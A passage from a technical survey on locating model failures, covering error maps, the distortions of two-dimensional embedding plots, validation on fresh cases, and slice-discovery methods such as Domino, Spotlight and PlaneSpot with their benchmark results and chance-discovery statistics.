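The map was less successful at finding individual errors. O'Brien and colleagues rejected an image if its leaf had a failure probability above 50%. They scored the result by F1, which combines the accuracy on accepted images with the share of correct predictions that were accepted. Accepting every prediction scored higher than using the map in 10 of the 15 combinations. The map did better when the network failed often, scoring higher in four of the six combinations with a failure rate of at least 15%.

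The two exceptions were among the largest shifts. One animal classifier, trained only on daytime pictures, misclassified 20% of a collection that included night pictures. The same network design misclassified 15% of images with a third of the usual resolution. Most failures fell outside the tested boxes, where the rule for finding errors assumed that images were classified correctly, so the rule missed them.

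Treating images with unknown outcomes as failures made the forecasts of overall performance almost exact in these two cases, but too pessimistic for most of the pedestrian collections. Because it is unclear from the record whether such images should count as failures, they need to be handled separately, for example by labelling a sample of them.

### Faults of two-dimensional pictures

People usually view an embedding as a two-dimensional scatter plot, with one dot per case and errors in a different colour. Such a plot can't preserve all the distances between points in hundreds of dimensions, so it may show clusters of errors that don't exist in the embedding and obscure ones that do.

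A two-dimensional plot of principal components can hide regions where the model often fails. It keeps the two directions in which the data vary most and discards the rest. The errors may depend on a discarded direction, because variance alone determines which directions are kept. Suppose the full embedding completely separates two groups of 100 cases, and the model is wrong on 60% of one group and none of the other. If the groups overlap in the plot, they appear as a single patch with an error rate of 30%.

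Flattening also makes distances look shorter. Two compounds that are at distance 1 and differ by the same amount in each of 20 descriptors appear only 0.32 apart when plotted on two of the descriptors. On that plot, a compound with a radius of 0.5 would seem to cover its neighbour, although it doesn't.

Flat pictures of the data can also show regions that don't exist. In a plane, at most three points can all be the same distance from each other, but in 512 dimensions 513 points can. Random data in many dimensions are close to equally spaced, so a flat picture has to put some points close together and others far apart, even though there are no real groups. Two popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, mainly keep each point near its closest neighbours, so they can split one continuous region into separate islands. The gaps between islands don't reliably indicate how different the cases are.

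A developer should therefore compute neighbours and error estimates in the full embedding and use the picture only to display them. Shuffling the errors among the dots and redrawing the picture a few times shows how many convincing patches appear by chance. The developer should also leave the space between dots uncoloured, because one spot in the picture corresponds to many places in the embedding, some of which may be far from any recorded case.

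### Testing a map on fresh cases

Before testing a map, the developer should settle every choice that shaped it, including the descriptors, k and the region boundaries. The test requires labelled cases that influenced none of these choices. Aniceto and colleagues found that ensemble spread looked far more reliable on the training data than on either of their other two sets.

The simplest test is to check the map's calibration on the fresh cases, one band of forecasts at a time. Cumulative figures, which Aniceto and colleagues used, can mislead. Suppose the first band contains 5 errors in 100 cases, the second 25 in 50 and the third 5 in 100. The cumulative error rates are 5%, 20% and 14%, so the third band looks much worse than the first, although both have an error rate of 5%.

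A region that seems unreliable should be tested on fresh cases. Suppose the map shows an error rate of 40% in some region, compared with a base rate of 10%. The developer labels 30 new cases from that region and decides beforehand to count seven or more errors as confirmation. If the region's true error rate is 10%, this will happen less than 3% of the time. If it is 40%, this will happen about 98% of the time. With 50 regions to test, however, at least one ordinary region would probably reach seven errors by chance, so the developer should require more errors or test the confirmed regions again.

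The test should also include cases outside the map's boundary. If predictions for these cases are no less accurate than predictions for cases inside it, as with the compounds outside the range of the P-glycoprotein tree, the boundary excludes usable predictions for no benefit. Sahigara and colleagues rejected only four test compounds, far too few for this comparison.

A second fresh set from a different source, such as another hospital or a later year, tests whether the map still works when the inputs change. If the overall error rate rises but the bands keep their order, the developer can recalibrate the forecasts and keep the regions. If the order changes, the developer has to build a new map.

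## Finding groups of similar failures

A local error estimate gives the likely error on one case, and a map shows the likely error across a region, but neither describes what the unreliable cases have in common. A developer who knows that the pedestrian model fails at night can collect more night photographs or keep the car off the road after dark. Those decisions are harder to make from a list of high-risk photographs.

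*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that believes its self-driving car model misses stop signs in snow. The company could test the model more in snowy regions or delay its release there. If the belief is wrong, that effort is wasted and may make the model worse elsewhere.

A useful failure group has an error rate well above the base rate, and its members share something a person can describe. Either property is easy to get alone. Any set of misclassified photographs has an error rate of 100%, and all photographs of blue cars have something in common.

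### Domino

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, look for groups with both properties in three steps:

1. **Embed.** Compute embeddings with a network trained on pairs of inputs and texts, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. For photographs they use CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with text.
2. **Group.** Fit a mixture model to the embeddings, right answers and predictions of held-out cases.
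3. **Describe.** Find the phrase whose embedding best matches each group.

The mixture model assumes that every case belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own normal distribution of embeddings, its own probabilities for the right answers and its own probabilities for the model's predictions. Fitting the model means maximizing

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma},$$

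where $S_j$ is membership of group $j$, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the embedding, right answer and prediction for case $i$. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating each case's membership and adjusting the groups to fit those memberships.

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the answers matter relative to the embedding. Suppose 90% of the photographs in groups A and B show a pedestrian, and the model answers "no pedestrian" on 90% of group A and 10% of group B. Judged by the answers alone, a missed pedestrian fits A nine times as well as B. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10, which raises this ratio to $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. The embedding can still outweigh it, because each number in the embedding contributes a separate factor. Domino shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, and at that length an average factor of 1.19 per number in favour of B is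 enough. Lowering $\gamma$ gives groups whose photographs look more alike but which may contain few errors.

Domino fits 25 groups and ranks them by

$$\sum_c |\hat p_c - p_c|,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the group whose right answer is class $c$ and $\hat p_c$ is the share that the model puts in that class. If every photograph in a group shows a pedestrian and the model misses half of them, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

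This score can miss a failure. Suppose half the photographs in a group taken at night show a pedestrian, and the model is wrong on half of those and half of the rest. It answers "pedestrian" for 50% of the group, which is the correct share, so the score is 0 even though the error rate is 50%. Domino can find this failure only by splitting the missed pedestrians and the false alarms into separate groups. The high $\gamma$ encourages this split, and so does starting with groups in which nearly all the cases have the same right answer and the same prediction.

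Domino describes a group by averaging the group's embeddings and subtracting the average embedding of its most common class. For missed pedestrians at night, the subtraction should remove most of what "pedestrian" contributes and leave something close to "night". Domino then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one that best matches the result.

### Other definitions of a group

#### Spotlight

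Domino divides up all the data, but d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search for one bad region at a time. They give each case a weight that falls with its distance from a movable centre $\mu$,

$$k_i = \max\bigl(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\bigr),$$

where $x_i$ is the case's embedding in the model's last hidden layer and $\tau$ sets the width of the region. They then choose $\mu$ and $\tau$ to maximize the weighted average loss, $\sum k_i \ell_i / \sum k_i$. This is a local error estimate computed at whichever point in the embedding makes it highest.

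Without a minimum total weight, the region would shrink to the single worst case, so the weight must be at least 2% of the number of cases for images and 5% for other data. Smaller regions were too selective to show a common theme, and larger ones were too broad. To find the next region, the method reduces the losses of the cases it has already covered and searches again.

One test used a language model that classifies product reviews as positive or negative. The first region contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently called negative because it had been trained only on English. By contrast, the individual reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, and averaging over a region filters out such isolated mistakes. On photographs of faces, the method found side views, young children and faces in shadow. The results for chest X-rays and a question-answering task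 were less clear.

#### PlaneSpot

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced PlaneSpot, which reduces the model's last hidden layer to two numbers per image. It adds the model's confidence in the right class as a third number, then groups the images by fitting a mixture of normal distributions. It ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors. A group with 30 errors in 100 images scores 9 and ranks above a group with 10 errors in 20 images, which scores 5.

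Plumb and colleagues reduce the embedding to two dimensions before clustering because clustering is usually easier in few dimensions, but this reduction can merge groups that are really separate.

#### Linked errors

Nguyen and Nguyen (2023) give an exact definition of a failure pattern in *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms*. They link two cases if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours, then remove every case that the model got right. In their tests, any connected set of at least ten remaining cases counts as a failure pattern. Because the link must be mutual, an isolated error can't be joined to a distant cluster.

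Correct predictions affect this definition only by taking up places among the neighbours, so the error rate around a pattern can still be modest. In one of the 15 test datasets, the classifier was wrong on 26% of cases and k was 24. Even if those errors were scattered at random, each misclassified case would have about six others among its neighbours, so connected sets of ten or more could easily form. Shuffling the errors among the cases and recounting the patterns would show how many to expect by chance.

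#### Fibres of Failure

*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) builds on Mapper, an existing algorithm from topological data analysis, the study of the shape of data. Here Mapper sorts cases into overlapping bands by the size of the error and other quantities, clusters the cases within each band, and connects clusters that share cases. Tightly connected clusters with large errors form a failure group.

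They also train a classifier to recognise new members of each group, so that they can correct the model's predictions for them. If the model predicts a quantity, they subtract the group's average error from its prediction. This is the signed correction described earlier, with the group in place of the neighbours. For a model that reads handwritten digits, they replace its answer with the right answer for the group.

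On images with a quarter of the pixels flipped at random, the correction raised the digit model's accuracy from 41.14% to 60.47%. This gain probably overstates the benefit, because the test images were new noisy versions of the same handwritten digits used to build the groups. In a cross-validation test on roughly equal numbers of clean and noisy images, accuracy rose from 69.40% to 75.83%. If accuracy on the clean images did not change, accuracy on the noisy ones rose by about 13 points.

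### Tests with planted failures

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's failure groups, so researchers plant some and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues prepared 1,235 settings with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They trained models on data with one of three defects:

- a kind of input that was rare in training;
- a misleading cue that often accompanied the right answer;
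- a kind of input with many wrong labels.

Domino recovered the planted group in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the defect.

A much simpler method, which groups cases by correct answer and prediction without using an embedding, did better on photographs with misleading cues. The chest drain example shows why this can work. If a model relies on drains to detect a collapsed lung, most of the cases it misses will be patients without a drain, so the missed cases already nearly match the failure group.

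The choice of embedding made a large difference elsewhere. For trained photograph classifiers, CLIP and a general image encoder did equally well, and both did better than the classifier's own last hidden layer. The share of a group's top ten cases that belonged to the planted group was nearly 15 percentage points higher with either of them. The gap was much smaller for misleading cues, presumably because a model that relies on a cue has to represent it.

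Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every failure group in advance so that they could also count false discoveries. They generated simple images and trained models to detect whether each contained a square. In training, they mislabeled images with certain combinations of features, such as a square and a circle. The models were right on 99% of images outside these groups and on almost none inside them.

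A planted group counted as found if the method's groups covered at least 80% of it, counting only groups with at least 80% of their members inside it. A second test used real photographs, with categories such as "zebras" or "elephants with people" as the planted groups, and set both thresholds at 50%. The comparison included Barlow, an earlier method based on decision trees.

| Method | Planted groups found, simple images | False groups, simple images | Planted groups found, photographs |
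|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer groups in the photographs, despite the looser limits. The methods also did worse when a model had two or three planted groups instead of one, often because they merged several groups. Most had more trouble with narrow groups than with broad ones.

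Natural failures may be even harder to find, because a model that is wrong on 30% of a group gives a much weaker signal than one that is wrong on nearly every member. The rankings also depend on the test, since Domino and PlaneSpot each did best in the test designed by its own team. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) later used Plumb and colleagues' simple images to compare another method with PlaneSpot.

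### What people conclude from the groups

Recovering a planted group is only useful if someone can work out what it means. Johnson and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to describe groups of photographs in which a model had failed to detect an object such as a giraffe or a train. Some groups came from Domino or PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of the model's errors. The students looked at 20 photographs from each group, wrote down where they thought the model did badly, and marked the photographs that matched their description.

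The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 points lower than the model's accuracy on the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough matching photographs to test.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted, out of 20 |
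|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Groups from both methods had significantly more photographs that fit the description than the random errors did, but only Domino's had a significantly higher share of correct descriptions. The 35% for random errors is higher than chance would explain. If the model detects an object 70% of the time, a sample of 15 photographs would show a 20-point gap by chance about 5% of the time. Presumably people can often guess from a few mistakes that small or half-hidden objects are hard to detect.

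A description was no more likely to be correct when it fitted most of the photographs in a group. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Plumb and colleagues describe how this can happen. Suppose a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. Every photograph in the group then shows zebras with people, so anyone who sees the group will conclude that the model always fails on such photographs.

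The students also disagreed with each other. Three of them described each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. For 30% of the groups, they gave three different descriptions. A failure group is therefore better treated as a source of several ideas to test than as a finding.

### Groups produced by chance

Even if a model's errors are completely random, a search through enough groups will find some that look bad. Suppose the base error rate is 10% and a developer examines 1,000 groups of 20 cases. A group reaches an error rate of 30% if it contains at least six errors. The probability of that is

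$$\sum_{j=6}^{20} \binom{20}{j}\, 0.1^{\,j}\, 0.9^{\,20-j} \approx 0.011,$$

so about 11 of the 1,000 groups will get there by luck. Two or three will have seven errors or more. Larger groups offer much better protection:

| Cases in each group | Chance of a 30% error rate by luck | Expected number among 1,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.1% | 11 |
| 50 | 0.007% | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.000002% | 0.00002 |

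These expected numbers hold even if the groups overlap, but they assume that the developer drew the groups without looking at the errors. A method that adjusts its boundaries to fit the errors is in effect choosing from many more than 1,000 groups. For example, if two errors happen to lie close together in a group of 20, a tighter boundary around them and their three nearest neighbours gives a group with a 40% error rate. Spotlight's minimum size limits this problem. In one test on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a region had to have a total weight of at least 1,000.

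Another way to limit the problem is to form the groups before looking at the errors. EvalTree (2025) groups a language model's test questions by descriptions of the skills they require. With 50 skills and 20 questions for each, we would expect about 0.6 groups to reach a 30% error rate by luck. Described skills are also easier to understand than regions of an embedding, but they can be too broad. The two questions about crates would probably both be grouped under subtraction, although the model fails only on the one that contains "all but".

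### Confirmation on fresh cases

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 groups have a true error rate of 40% and the rest have a true error rate of 10%. About nine of the 10 bad groups will have at least six errors in their original 20 cases, but so will about 11 of the ordinary groups. More than half of the groups that look bad are therefore false alarms, and nothing in those 20 cases reliably distinguishes them from the bad groups.

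The developer can separate the bad groups from the ordinary ones with relatively few new labels. If the developer labels 20 new cases from each of the 20 suspicious groups, 400 in all, and again requires six errors, seven or eight of the bad groups will pass. The expected number of ordinary groups that pass is only about 0.1. If each group contains a thousandth of all inputs, the developer may have to compute embeddings for about 20,000 new photographs to find 20 from each group, but only those 400 need labels.

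The developer must assign new cases to groups without regard to whether the model got them right. Domino's groups depend partly on right answers and predictions, so if the developer assigned new cases with the full mixture model, new errors would tend to land in the groups with many errors, and almost any group would seem confirmed. Using only the mixture model's embedding part avoids this. A forecast for a query case also has to use only that part, because the case's right answer is unknown.

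A region of the embedding can also pass a test that a description of it fails. Suppose the pedestrian model is wrong on 40% of night photographs with headlight glare and on 5% of other night photographs, and a fifth of night photographs have glare. A region that contains only the photographs with glare will pass. If someone describes that region as "night", new photographs that match the description will have an error rate of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 5% = 12%, and the description will fail. The developer should then look for a narrower description before dismissing the group.

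Johnson and colleagues tested descriptions in this way, but used photographs from the same collection that the algorithms had searched. Newly collected photographs would have made the test stricter. The researchers suggest that future tools should also show users counterexamples, meaning cases that fit the description but the model got right.

### Searching near known failures

All the methods above start from labelled cases. Nguyen and Nguyen consider a developer who has a finished classifier and a large collection of unlabelled cases, and wants to find failure patterns with as few labels as possible. In each round, their method selects 25 cases for people to label, then re-estimates the chance of error for every remaining case.

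The estimate comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives more weight to nearby labelled cases, as a weighted neighbour average does, and to cases for which the classifier predicted a similar class. After the search confirms a pattern of at least ten linked errors, the method treats those errors as correct predictions. This lowers the estimates around them, so the search moves elsewhere.

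Choosing the 25 cases with the highest estimates could waste labels on near-duplicates. The method therefore scores a whole batch by the determinant of a matrix,

$$L = \vartheta S + (1-\vartheta) P,$$

where $S$ contains the similarities between cases, $P$ has the estimated error probabilities on its diagonal, and $\vartheta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\vartheta = 1$, the determinant for two cases with similarity $s$ is $1 - s^2$ if nothing has been labelled yet. That is 0.19 for a similarity of 0.9 and 0.99 for a similarity of 0.1, so the method prefers varied batches. With $\vartheta = 0$, it simply takes the cases with the highest estimated probability of error.

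The table shows averages over the 15 datasets, each of which had about 6,000 cases.

| How the method chose cases | Share labelled before the first pattern | Patterns found with 10% labelled | Patterns found with 20% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33% | 1% | 6% |
| Estimated error only | 11% | 24% | 33% |
| Equal mixture | 16% | 17% | 31% |
| Variety only | 36% | 0% | 7% |

Searching near known errors was much faster than choosing at random. Two standard methods for choosing training data did worse than random choice, probably because they are designed to find cases that would improve a model rather than clusters of errors.

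This success is weak evidence about how common locality is, because the definition of a pattern requires errors to be close together in the embedding the search uses. Errors outside a pattern counted as noise. The share of errors that belonged to a pattern ranged from about 13% in one dataset to 79% in another, and depended partly on the chosen k. In the dataset with the lowest share, no method had found a pattern after labelling 20% of the cases.

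*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) applies a similar search to language models. Its knowledge base contains far too many paragraphs to test a model on all of them. The algorithm, Stochastic Error Ascent, starts with some questions the model got wrong and retrieves paragraphs similar to the ones those questions were about. It tests the model on questions about the new paragraphs and repeats the process until the budget runs out. It also records which errors led to which others and drops unproductive starting points.

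The gain from searching among the neighbours of known errors depends on $s$, the share of those neighbours that the model also gets wrong. If the base error rate is $p_0$, the first step of the search finds $s/p_0$ times as many errors per label as random choice. For the pedestrian model, $s$ is 46% and $p_0$ is 10%, so the first step finds 4.6 times as many errors per label.

Even weak locality makes the search worthwhile. If the rescaled statistic $r$ is only 0.05, $s$ is 14.5%, and the search finds 45% more errors than random choice. But when $r$ is this low, a forecast from ten neighbours should still rely mostly on the base error rate. So if a method finds many new errors near old ones, some locality exists, but it may be too weak for useful forecasts about single cases.

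The gain could also come from differences between broad subjects. If a language model is weak in medicine, a search that starts from medical errors may find more errors simply by staying within medicine. A fairer baseline would be random paragraphs from the same subjects.

A guided search is also a form of selective labelling, so the developer should note in the error record how each error was found, and estimate the base error rate only from cases labelled at random.
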